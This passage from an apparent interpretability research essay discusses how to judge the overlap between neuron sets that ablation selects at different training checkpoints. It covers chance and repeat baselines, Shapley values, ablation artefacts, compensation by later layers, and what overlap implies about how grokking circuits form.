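where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The top of the fraction counts the possible late sets with *k* neurons from the early set and the rest from the other 600, and the bottom counts all possible late sets. The probability that all 8 are shared is about 0.0006, and the probability that none are is about 0.016. Less extreme results are hard to interpret with so few neurons. Chance alone would produce six or more shared neurons about 5% of the time, and one or none about 11% of the time. (Bhaskar and colleagues made a similar calculation for the attention heads shared by their BERT subnetworks.)

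Large networks have the opposite problem, because almost any overlap is statistically significant. Pythia-1b has 131,072 neurons of the kind Yao and colleagues studied, so random sets of 555 and 83 neurons would share 0.35 on average, and four or more only about once in 2,000 draws. But if the real sets had shared four, 79 of the 83 later neurons would still have been new. A tiny probability shows that the sets are related, which is weaker than showing that most of the later circuit came from the earlier one.

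### Why uniform chance is too easy to beat

The calculation above assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, but some parts of a network matter for almost every behaviour. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the parts of language models that predict the next word or word fragment from the current one alone. These subnetworks can contain less than 0.2% of a model's parameters and still be critical to its performance. They also overlap significantly with subnetworks trained to prune the model as well as possible. Parts like these are likely to appear in both the early and late sets, whatever behaviour a researcher studies.

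The effect is visible in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024), which compares circuits that each contain 5% of a model's parameters. Circuits for different datasets overlapped by 13–18%, while the overlap with a random circuit was 5%. The paper calls these similarities "non-negligible", but they could come from parameters that the model needs for nearly everything. Random sets are an equally weak standard for judging a circuit's performance. All 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted outperformed each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

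The uniform baseline can be misleading when some neurons matter for almost everything. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 neurons are general-purpose in this way, and that the early set contains all 100 of them and 300 of the other 900. The late set contains 6 general-purpose neurons and 2 others, and 7 of these 8 are also in the early set. The 6 general-purpose neurons were bound to be shared, and each of the other 2 had a one in three chance, so the expected overlap is 6.7 and at least 7 would be shared more than half the time. The uniform baseline puts the probability of sharing at least 7 below 1%, which makes the overlap look like much stronger evidence of inheritance than it is.

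### Stricter baselines

This corrected calculation is an example of a matched baseline. The researcher divides the neurons into groups that differ in how likely they are to be selected, then works out the expected overlap within each group and adds up the results:

expected overlap = sum over groups of (early neurons in group × late neurons in group) / (all neurons in group).

The groups can be layers, levels of general importance, or combinations of the two. If there are too many groups for a simple formula, a computer can draw thousands of random sets with the right number of neurons from each group.

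Li and Subramani's results show why random control sets should match a circuit's mix of parts as well as its size. Whole layers of neurons made up about 4% of the parts they considered in Llama-3.2-3B, but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set of the same size would consist almost entirely of attention heads. To judge the effects of ablation, they therefore used control sets with the same mix of parts as the circuit. The same matching works for overlap.

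Researchers who match neurons by general importance to estimate chance overlap need to measure that importance on behaviours other than the one under study. Otherwise, the chance estimate will include the overlap they are trying to test. Even a well-matched baseline can be too strict, because if the later circuit did grow out of general-purpose neurons, the resulting overlap will be counted as chance.

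Another option is to select neurons for an unrelated task at the same two checkpoints. If A is the behaviour of interest and B is the unrelated task, the researcher compares the overlap between early A and late A with two cross-task overlaps, early A with late B and early B with late A. If all three are about equal, the two A sets share only what any two tasks would share.

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, though not across phases of training. With one method, circuits made of attention heads and whole layers had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across different tasks, higher than the 0.23 between the circuits that their two methods found for the *same* task. Circuits made of individual neurons had almost no overlap across tasks, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. A baseline from an unrelated task is therefore most important when a study compares large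 components, but it is worth including for neurons too, since these results come from only a few language models.

A network trained only on modular addition has no unrelated task for comparison, but researchers can still match its neurons by layer, by how often they fire, or by the size of their weights before training.

### The repeat baseline

Two analyses of the same checkpoint rarely select exactly the same neurons, so an overlap below 1 does not by itself show that the circuit has changed. The repeat baseline measures how much their selections overlap when only the data or the random seed differs. This value is a practical upper limit on the overlap between phases.

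This ceiling varies widely. Csordás and colleagues trained ten image classifiers and tested ten random pairs of image classes in each. For every pair, they trained two separate masks to find the weights involved, and the two masks had an average Jaccard index of 0.93. For connections in language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports an average of 0.56 when the same data was resampled and 0.80 when the prompts were reworded. It tentatively suggests 0.8, over at least 100 resamplings, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the task slightly can also lower the overlap. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average Jaccard values between 0.30 and 0.66. A value of 0.5 between two phases could therefore mean that much of the circuit has changed, or that the circuit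 is the same and the method is noisy.

The repeat should differ from the comparison between phases only in the checkpoint. If the repeat uses fresh examples, the comparison between phases should too. The set sizes should also match. To get a suitable ceiling for comparing 8 neurons with 400, the researcher should take the top 8 neurons from one analysis of the late checkpoint and count how many are in the top 400 from a second analysis of that checkpoint, rather than compare two late sets of 8. The researcher should then do the same at the early checkpoint. Size matters because the lower part of a ranking is usually less reliable. When Yao and colleagues scored one model's neurons in two slightly different ways, the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

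A low repeat baseline doesn't always indicate noise, however, because one model may contain several equally faithful circuits, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls "circuit non-uniqueness". Non-uniqueness can also mislead a researcher when the repeat baseline is high. A method might always select one of two interchangeable groups of neurons at the early checkpoint and always select the other at the late checkpoint. The change would then look like replacement even if both groups had been working throughout.

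### Reporting overlap between the two limits

With both limits known, a researcher can report where the observed overlap falls between them:

position = (observed − chance) / (repeat − chance).

All three figures must use the same measure, and the chance figure should come from the strictest baseline available. Suppose 6 of the 8 late neurons are in the early set, so containment is 0.75. If chance gives 0.40 and repeated analyses give 0.95, the position is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. With 5 shared neurons it would be 0.41, and with 7 it would be 0.86. Because one neuron changes the position this much, it should always appear with the raw counts and the range across repeats. If the repeat baseline is close to chance, the formula divides by a number near zero, and the comparison isn't useful.

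Csordás and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing only when it is far from a reference value. In one of their experiments, sharing was below 20% where they had expected 100%. To check that their method could detect sharing, they edited a network so that two separate additions had to use the same hidden weights. The method detected almost complete sharing in the hidden layers.

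### When are two neurons the same neuron?

Neurons are easy to track within one training run because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network. Neuron 17 at step 1,000 is the same unit as neuron 17 at step 10,000, even if it computes something different by then. This fails if the training procedure removes, replaces or reorders neurons.

Neuron numbers aren't comparable across separate training runs. If you swap neurons 17 and 203 in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Two runs with different random starting weights could therefore learn the same circuit in different positions.

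To compare runs, researchers first have to match their neurons, for example by recording activations on the same inputs and pairing the neurons that respond most similarly. The chance baseline has to be computed with the same matching, because a search for similar pairs will find some even in unrelated networks. Matched neurons are also only similar in function, since a neuron in one run can't have developed from a neuron in another. To study where a circuit came from, it is better to compare checkpoints within each run and then see whether the results agree across runs, as Yao and colleagues did for 11 runs.

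### Comparing every pair of checkpoints

The overlap between the early and late sets of active neurons measures how similar they are, but not how the network got from one to the other. The invented figures below give the overlaps between equal-sized sets at four checkpoints in two cases. The overlap between the first and last checkpoints is the same in both.

| Checkpoints compared | One abrupt change | Steady change |
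|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first case, most of the change happens between checkpoints 2 and 3, and a researcher can check whether test accuracy rises at the same time. In the second, neurons are replaced gradually. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would be misleading here, because each step looks fairly stable. A full table can also show neurons that drop out and later return. If checkpoints 1 and 3 are more alike than 1 and 2, either some neurons came back or the analysis of checkpoint 2 was unreliable.

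*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) comes close to this approach. It uses the Jaccard index to compare the components of each checkpoint's circuit with those at all previous checkpoints, then averages each result with the one before. The averaging reduces noise but makes sudden changes look more gradual. The full table would show which checkpoints differ. The repeat baseline for each checkpoint belongs on the table's diagonal, where the checkpoint is compared with itself. Each of the other cells needs its own chance baseline, because the selected sets change in size during training.

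## When does ablation pick out the wrong neurons?

The measured overlap depends on how accurately the neurons were selected at each checkpoint. Ablation is the most direct way to select them, but it can miss neurons that contribute heavily to the behaviour and pick out others that have little to do with it. These errors would mostly add noise if they were equally common at both checkpoints, but some are more likely at one stage of training than at the other, and these can determine how much overlap is found.

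### Neurons that can replace each other

Suppose that neurons A and B produce a right answer, and that the network scores 1 when it gives this answer and 0 when it doesn't. Ablating one neuron at a time measures how much the network's score drops without that neuron. If either neuron is enough to produce the answer, the drop is 0 for each, although removing both destroys the behaviour. If the answer needs both neurons, the drop is 1 for each, so the two drops add up to 2 although the network's score was only 1.

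Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither passes the test "without this, it wouldn't have happened". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies philosophical work on causation to neural networks.

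Running the test in reverse finds the neurons that ablation misses. The researcher starts with both neurons removed and restores A. If either neuron alone is enough to produce the answer, restoring A brings the answer back. If both are needed, restoring A alone has no effect, but ordinary ablation already identifies A. Mueller recommends using both tests and counting a neuron as a cause if it passes either.

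Shapley values combine the two tests in one number. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's reward among its members. For a network, you add the neurons one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the score rises when a given neuron joins. With two neurons there are only two orders, so A's Shapley value is the average of its removal and restoration scores:

| Test of neuron A | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
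|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when A alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in score when A alone is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use the general formula for *n* neurons,

φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all sets S without *i* of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where V(S) is the score when only the neurons in S are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. Interchangeable neurons always get equal values. If the network scores 0 with no neurons working, all the values add up to its full score.

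The drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation for the addition network's 512 neurons would have to test 2⁵¹² sets, a number with 155 digits, so researchers average over a random sample of orders instead. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on an image classifier with 2,976 filters, which play the role of neurons in such networks. Plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter. Concentrating the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters, which is still thousands of times as much computation as ablating each filter once. The rankings do find filters that matter. In a larger classifier, removing the 20 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 8%, whereas removing 20 random ones made no difference.

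### How redundancy biases the comparison between phases

Suppose a behaviour has four steps, and neurons 1 to 4 each carry out one. At the early checkpoint, neurons 5 to 8 duplicate neurons 1 to 4. Training then silences the duplicates, leaving only neurons 1 to 4 in the later circuit. All four did the same jobs in the earlier circuit, so the true containment is 4/4, or 1.

Single-neuron ablation, by contrast, selects none of the eight neurons at the early checkpoint, because each has a working duplicate and removing any one has no effect. At the late checkpoint it selects all four survivors, because each is essential. The two sets have no neurons in common, so the Jaccard index is 0, and containment is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Always selecting a fixed number of neurons doesn't help, because the early set would then be filled with whichever neurons happened to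 have the largest random effects.

This error biases the test against the compression account. If training builds the later circuit by merging and simplifying a larger earlier one, the earlier circuit should contain the kind of redundancy that makes ablation miss neurons. The parallel-circuit account predicts low overlap even without this error. An overlap near zero is therefore consistent with both accounts when the researcher has removed neurons one at a time.

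Shapley values can correct the error, but only with the right threshold. In the example, each early neuron has a value of 1/8 and each late neuron a value of 1/4. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would again select no neurons early and all four late. A better rule is to keep the highest-ranked neurons until their values add up to a set share of the total, such as 90%. This selects all eight neurons early and all four late, which gives the correct containment of 1.

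Searching for the smallest faithful set finds a working early circuit but keeps only one neuron from each duplicate pair. If the choice within each pair is random, the early set will contain two of the four later neurons on average, and all four in only one of 16 searches. Repeating the search in different random orders and keeping every neuron that appears at least once solves this, since five searches have a 97% chance of finding any given neuron. Keeping only the neurons that appear in most searches removes noise but could also remove many of the duplicates, each of which appears in only about half the searches, so the overlap is worth calculating both ways.

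The eight-neuron example is an argument about the method, not a finding about real networks. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks, which often work almost as well after researchers remove many of their parts. But as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. In these models, the effects of similar parts usually add up. If two neurons each add 5 to the right answer's logit, the model may still answer correctly without one of them, but the logit falls from 10 to 5, so a researcher who measures logits will find both neurons.

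Ablation can also miss neurons in either circuit during the long period when the memorising and generalising circuits are both active. For example, removing a neuron from the generalising circuit may not change the network's answer to a training example, because the network has also memorised that answer. This is another reason to use a more sensitive measure than whether the answer is still right.

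### Metrics that cannot register an effect

Accuracy changes only when another answer becomes more likely than the right one. Probability is more sensitive, but it barely changes when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a clear case of this in GPT-2 small. They studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a pen to", where the right answer is "Tom". Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the right name's score. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by altering the sentence, restoring one head's original activation at a time, and checking whether the probability of the right name changed by an unusual amount. Altering the sentence reduced this probability to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most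 0.03, and the cut-off for detection was 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. When they replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits instead revealed both heads in each version of the test.

The same problem can make a neuron seem to leave a circuit during training. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a neuron adds 4 to the right answer's lead in logits at both checkpoints. If the lead is 2 at the early checkpoint, removing the neuron lowers the right answer's probability from 0.88 to 0.12. If the lead has grown to 10 by the late checkpoint, removing the neuron lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. The effect on probability is over 300 times smaller, although the neuron contributes as much as before. With any threshold between the two effects,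 the neuron would be counted as part of the circuit only at the early checkpoint.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference in logits, which is also unaffected by parts that raise every candidate answer equally. For the addition network, a researcher could subtract the average logit of the 112 wrong answers from the right answer's logit, then express each neuron's effect as a share of this difference at the same checkpoint. In the two-answer example, the neuron accounts for 40% of the difference late in training, which is above any sensible threshold.

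### What to put in the neuron's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can do damage. The replacement removes the information the neuron carried, which the paper calls deletion, and it can also introduce false or contradictory information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the neuron was contributing.

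Each of the usual replacement values can give the rest of the network misleading input. If a neuron's activation always lies between 10 and 12, setting it to zero produces a value that never occurred in training, and the network may fail even if nothing depended on where in that range the activation fell. Using the average, 11, avoids this, but averages can also produce combinations that never occur. Mueller gives an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so replacing both with their averages puts them at its centre. This could easily matter in the addition network, which represents numbers as positions on circles. A value taken from another input is always one the neuron can produce, but it may conflict with the other neurons' activations. For example, one neuron may support the answer 37 while the rest support 52.

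Li and Janson's solution is to use the constant that does the least damage,

a* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(output with hᵢ = *a*, output of the full network).

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing.

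Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and whole layers of neurons in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods was therefore spoofing. The choice of method also changed how the parts were ranked. As a reference, Li and Janson ranked the parts by the effect of swapping in activations from nearly identical sentences with different names. The correlation with this ranking was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Methods that rank the parts so differently will usually select different sets of them.

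The evidence on single neurons is less clear. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama removed random sets of neurons inside the attention layers of four models. Removing half of these neurons from the language model Mistral 7B lowered accuracy from 60% to 51% when each neuron's activation was replaced with its most common value, to 50% with mean ablation, and to 48% with zero ablation. Using activations taken from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. In an image model, zero, mean and most-common values gave nearly the same results.

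Replacing activations with zero probably did well in these tests because most of the neurons had activations centred on zero. Many of the neurons that researchers compare across training can't have negative activations, so zero may be far from typical for those that fire often. Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons at random, so their results measure how much damage each replacement does, not which neurons it would lead a researcher to select.

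When a method compares two runs, its results can also depend on how the input is altered. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to key words with replacing them with similar words. In one test on factual recall, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. Noise also disrupted attention heads that copy the right name. These heads normally gave that name 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible, because this keeps the input close to what the model normally handles.

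Using the same replacement value at both checkpoints can create a false difference between phases. Suppose a neuron's typical activation drifts from near 0 early in training to near 10 later. Setting it to zero would cause little spoofing early and a lot late, so the neuron would seem to have joined the circuit. Finding the best constant separately at each checkpoint avoids this but requires an extra optimisation for every neuron. Recalculating the mean at each checkpoint is a compromise that needs less computation.

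### Effects that later layers hide

When a researcher removes part of a deep network, later layers may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time and measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the top answer's logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late layers of neurons that had been lowering the logit also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain this.

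McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several sizes and families also compensate for the removal of single attention heads. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

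Part of this is a side effect of how these models scale their activations. Before producing their outputs, they divide their final activations by a factor that grows with the activations' size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head lowers the factor from 10 to 9.8. The remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.8, so the logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution.

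Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for most of the subtraction, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors for more than 16% of the words studied, so a researcher can't just list the compensating neurons and freeze them.

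Ablation is still useful despite compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate leaves them above the threshold. The errors fall on borderline parts, which can make up much of a selected set when many neurons each contribute a little. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the dividing factor fixed, or changing the signal along one path through the network instead of replacing a part's whole output. Mueller adds that once researchers have found the main parts, they can remove them and search again for backups.

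All 512 neurons in the addition network are in the same layer, so none of them can compensate for the removal of another. Compensation is a much more serious problem in language models. If it becomes stronger during training, a neuron could keep its role and still fall below the threshold at the later checkpoint.

Ablation can also miss neurons that compute a circuit's intermediate results. Mueller examined a published circuit that continues numbered lists in a small language model. The circuit included a component that recognises sequences, but nothing that fed into it. When he repeated the search with that component's activation as the target, he found detectors for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A later circuit might keep such detectors and replace everything after them, and a search that measures only effects on the final answer could miss this reuse.

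### Several circuits can pass the same test

A faithfulness test checks a whole selected set by ablating everything outside it, but the result also depends on how the test is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices behind every such test. Two of them, the size of the parts and the replacement value, also affect the search for a circuit. The other four are whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, which positions in the text to ablate, whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Each of the seven earlier studies they compared differed from all the others in at least one of the six choices. They found that apparently minor changes often led to significantly different scores. For example, the researchers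 who found the circuit for indirect object identification described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection between the remaining heads open, including those outside the circuit.

A high score can also be misleading. A common faithfulness score is the right answer's lead in logits when only the circuit runs, divided by its lead in the full model. If the full model's lead is 3 and the circuit omits a head that reduces it by 0.6, the circuit scores 3.6/3, or 120%. The score is above 100% because the circuit leaves out part of how the model works. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and they ask researchers to state exactly what they claim about a circuit.

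A better search and a fixed test don't guarantee finding one true circuit, even in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, so a poor search could not explain any disagreement. Many different circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and each had several valid interpretations. The 2026 work on non-uniqueness and repeated searches found a similar variety of circuits in much larger models.

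Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it may be enough for it to predict or control a network's behaviour. An overlap test needs more than that, because it treats any difference between the two selected sets as a change in the network. One remedy is to look for the most similar pair of faithful circuits. After finding the early circuit, the researcher searches the late network again, with a smaller penalty for keeping neurons from the early set. If this search still finds little overlap, non-uniqueness becomes a much less likely reason for the difference. The search will favour neurons with the smaller penalty, so the chance baseline should come from the same search with a random set of neurons in place of the early one.

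### Neurons that serve several features

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as French words and dates. Ablating one removes all of its functions, including those irrelevant to the behaviour under study. If a neuron adds 2 to an answer's logit through a stored training example and 3 through a wave used for addition, setting it to zero removes all 5 and doesn't show how much came from each.

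Redundancy makes overlap look too low, but neurons with several functions can make it look too high. Suppose a neuron stores answers at the early checkpoint and belongs to the addition algorithm at the late one. Ablation selects it both times, so the comparison counts it as shared even though its function has changed. The neuron may also serve both functions for a while as one fades and the other grows.

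Researchers can sometimes remove one of a neuron's functions and leave the others in place. For subject–verb agreement, they can take the neuron's activation on "the managers" and insert it into a run on "the manager". This changes the information about grammatical number and preserves most of what the two inputs have in common. It doesn't work for addition, where changing an input number changes both the stored answer and the position on the circle. Removing particular frequencies from the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did, makes more sense there, but it requires knowing the algorithm in advance.

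Sparse autoencoders, a more general approach, are additional networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher can then ablate one feature instead of a whole neuron. Mueller warns that an autoencoder trained on one model may not work after someone substantially retrains or edits that model. Two checkpoints from different phases of training may differ at least as much. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint avoids this problem, but each autoencoder numbers its features differently, so the researcher has to match them before measuring overlap.

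## What do low and high overlap imply about how the later circuit arose?

Suppose that a researcher has avoided the errors of ablation and identified the right neurons at both checkpoints. Getting from their overlap to a conclusion about training takes an argument with three premises:

1. Compression keeps the earlier circuit's neurons, so it should produce high overlap.
2. Circuits that develop separately use different neurons, so they should produce low overlap.
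3. The later circuit arose in one of these two ways.

If all three are true, low overlap implies that the later circuit developed separately, and high overlap implies that it formed by compression of the earlier one. Researchers reason this way. For example, Merrill and colleagues suggested that grokking in their parity network comes from competition between two "largely distinct" subnetworks, one dense and one sparse.

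The claim that there are only two possibilities is doubtful, because the later circuit may reuse part of the earlier one and replace the rest. The claims about what each account predicts are also false in realistic cases.

### Compression can leave few shared neurons

Pope's toy case does not specify which attention head ends up storing both answers. If a head other than the original two stores them, the circuit has become simpler by merging, but the overlap is zero. Compression therefore predicts high overlap only if the merged circuit stays in the neurons that held the old circuits.

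Even if most neurons stay in place at every step, few of them may remain at the end. Suppose that a circuit has 100 neurons and that, before each of the next 30 checkpoints, training replaces a random 10% of the current set with neurons that have never belonged to it. After *n* steps, the expected share of original neurons is

0.9ⁿ,

which is 48% after 7 steps and about 4% after 30. Neighbouring checkpoints share 90 neurons, but the first and last share only about 4. In a network of 1,000 neurons, two random sets of 100 would share 10, so the overlap between the endpoints is lower than chance, although each version of the circuit kept 90% of the one before. If neurons could return, the overlap would level off near chance instead.

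The attention heads that perform a function in a language model can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. Xu tested every head at ten checkpoints in each of three models. The overlap between the first induction circuit to appear and the final one, measured by the Jaccard index, was only 0.29 to 0.33, although the models could continue patterns throughout. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended over 150 times as strongly to the correct position as to others. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1, while another head's had risen from 25 to 165.

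The final circuits contain only three to six heads, so one head changes the figure a lot. In OLMo 1B, another of the models, no head dropped out. Its first circuit must have been a single head, which two more later joined. That gives a Jaccard index of 0.33 but a containment of 1, so the index is nearly the same for replacement in one model and growth in the other. Xu also found that some heads still mattered to the behaviour after losing the attention pattern the test detects, so the real turnover is probably smaller than the index suggests.

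A model can also keep the same algorithm while the parts that carry it out change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes a head in Pythia-160m that began copying names after about 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such functions, and measurements of the three main steps in the model's algorithm for indirect object identification stayed stable. Low overlap between two checkpoints can therefore occur with almost no change in the algorithm, although these cases don't involve a change from memorising to generalising.

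Two circuits that develop separately can produce the same pattern of overlap as one circuit growing into another. Suppose two separate circuits have 100 neurons each, and training slowly weakens one while strengthening the other. At each checkpoint, ten neurons from the old circuit become too weak to count as active, and ten from the new one become strong enough. Neighbouring checkpoints then share 90% of their active neurons, but after ten steps the first and last sets have none in common.

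A researcher with all the intermediate sets can sometimes tell these cases apart by counting how many neurons ever took part. The takeover involves 200 neurons, each of which either leaves once or joins once. The 30-step handover involves 400, about 200 of which join and later leave. But if a handover replaces each original neuron exactly once and then stops, the counts are identical too, and the cases differ only in whether each new neuron has the same function as the one it replaced.

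### Circuits can affect each other without sharing neurons

Low overlap also leaves open how much the earlier circuit affected the later one's training. Both circuits contribute to the same output, and that output determines the gradients. With the usual loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer, the slope for the right answer's logit *z* is

∂L/∂z = p − 1.

At the start of training on addition modulo 113, the model gives the correct answer to a training example a probability *p* of about 1/113, so the slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is about −0.99. Once the memorising circuit has raised *p* to 0.95, the slope is −0.05. Every neuron that contributes to this logit then gets about a twentieth as much gradient through it from that example, including neurons in a generalising circuit that plays no part in storing the answer.

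A commenter on Kaarel and Dmitry's conversation described a similar mechanism, in which memorised answers get good gradients early and leave less loss for the generalising circuit to reduce. As weight decay weakens those answers, the generalising circuit becomes more necessary and its gradients grow again. The slowdown may be smaller than twentyfold, since optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients before using them. Still, the earlier circuit can greatly change how fast the later one learns, even if they share no neurons. Zero overlap therefore rules out inherited neurons, but it doesn't show that the later circuit would have developed the same way without the earlier one.

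### Separate circuits can share neurons

Networks can learn two solutions in different places. To check that their methods could detect a real difference between circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue required the network to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts, and the circuit search then found the difference. However, these networks had a cue for which rule to use, whereas a network that groks has no such signal to keep memorisation and generalisation apart.

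The blog post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes a network that learned two solutions without a cue. Each training image contained a digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label, and the network learned to use both at comparable rates. The researchers could change the weights in a direction that preserved one solution and disabled the other. This shows that the solutions were separate in weight space, but they could still have involved the same neurons.

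The choice of early checkpoint can create high overlap even when the circuits share no neurons. The generalising circuit starts to form long before test accuracy rises, so even a correct analysis of the memorisation period may pick up some of its neurons. Suppose the early set has 200 memorising neurons and 50 generalising ones, and the late set has 60 generalising neurons, including those 50. Containment is 50/60, or 0.83, although no neuron belonged to both circuits. Comparing the late set with several earlier checkpoints would reveal this, because containment would start near chance and rise as generalising neurons became active. If the later circuit came from the memorising neurons, containment should be high from the start of memorisation.

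### Overwriting

In overwriting, the same neurons lose one function and learn another, so the overlap is high, but the later function need not be a simpler version of the earlier one. In Doshi and colleagues' work on modular addition, some neurons convert from memorising to generalising.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a possible example of one circuit growing into another. They studied induction heads and function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They scored individual heads for both functions at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, but didn't measure overlap between phases. Induction appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vectors at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores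 earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone that helps a head learn the more complex function, or the heads may perform both functions and only seem to abandon induction as their attention spreads over more tasks. They found more support for the stepping-stone explanation. Removing function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced performance, which is hard to explain if the more complex function depends on being combined with induction. But the stepping-stone explanation doesn't account for function vector heads that never had high induction scores. It therefore remained unclear whether the earlier function helped to produce the later one, even with a record of what each head did throughout training, which contains much more information than a measure of overlap.

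### Shared machinery and limited capacity

Two circuits for the same task usually have to read the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. If the parts that do this stay in place, they add to the overlap even when the parts between them are replaced. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits in language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Fine-tuning mostly added parts in the middle and later layers and changed connections in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed very little. Comparing whole circuits would count those early layers as inherited even if everything after them were new. Measuring the overlap separately for each layer avoids this. The problem is smaller in the one-layer addition network, where all the neurons being compared are in the same layer.

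Small networks may also have too few neurons to keep two circuits apart. If the circuits need *a* and *b* neurons and the network has *N*, they must share at least

a + b − N

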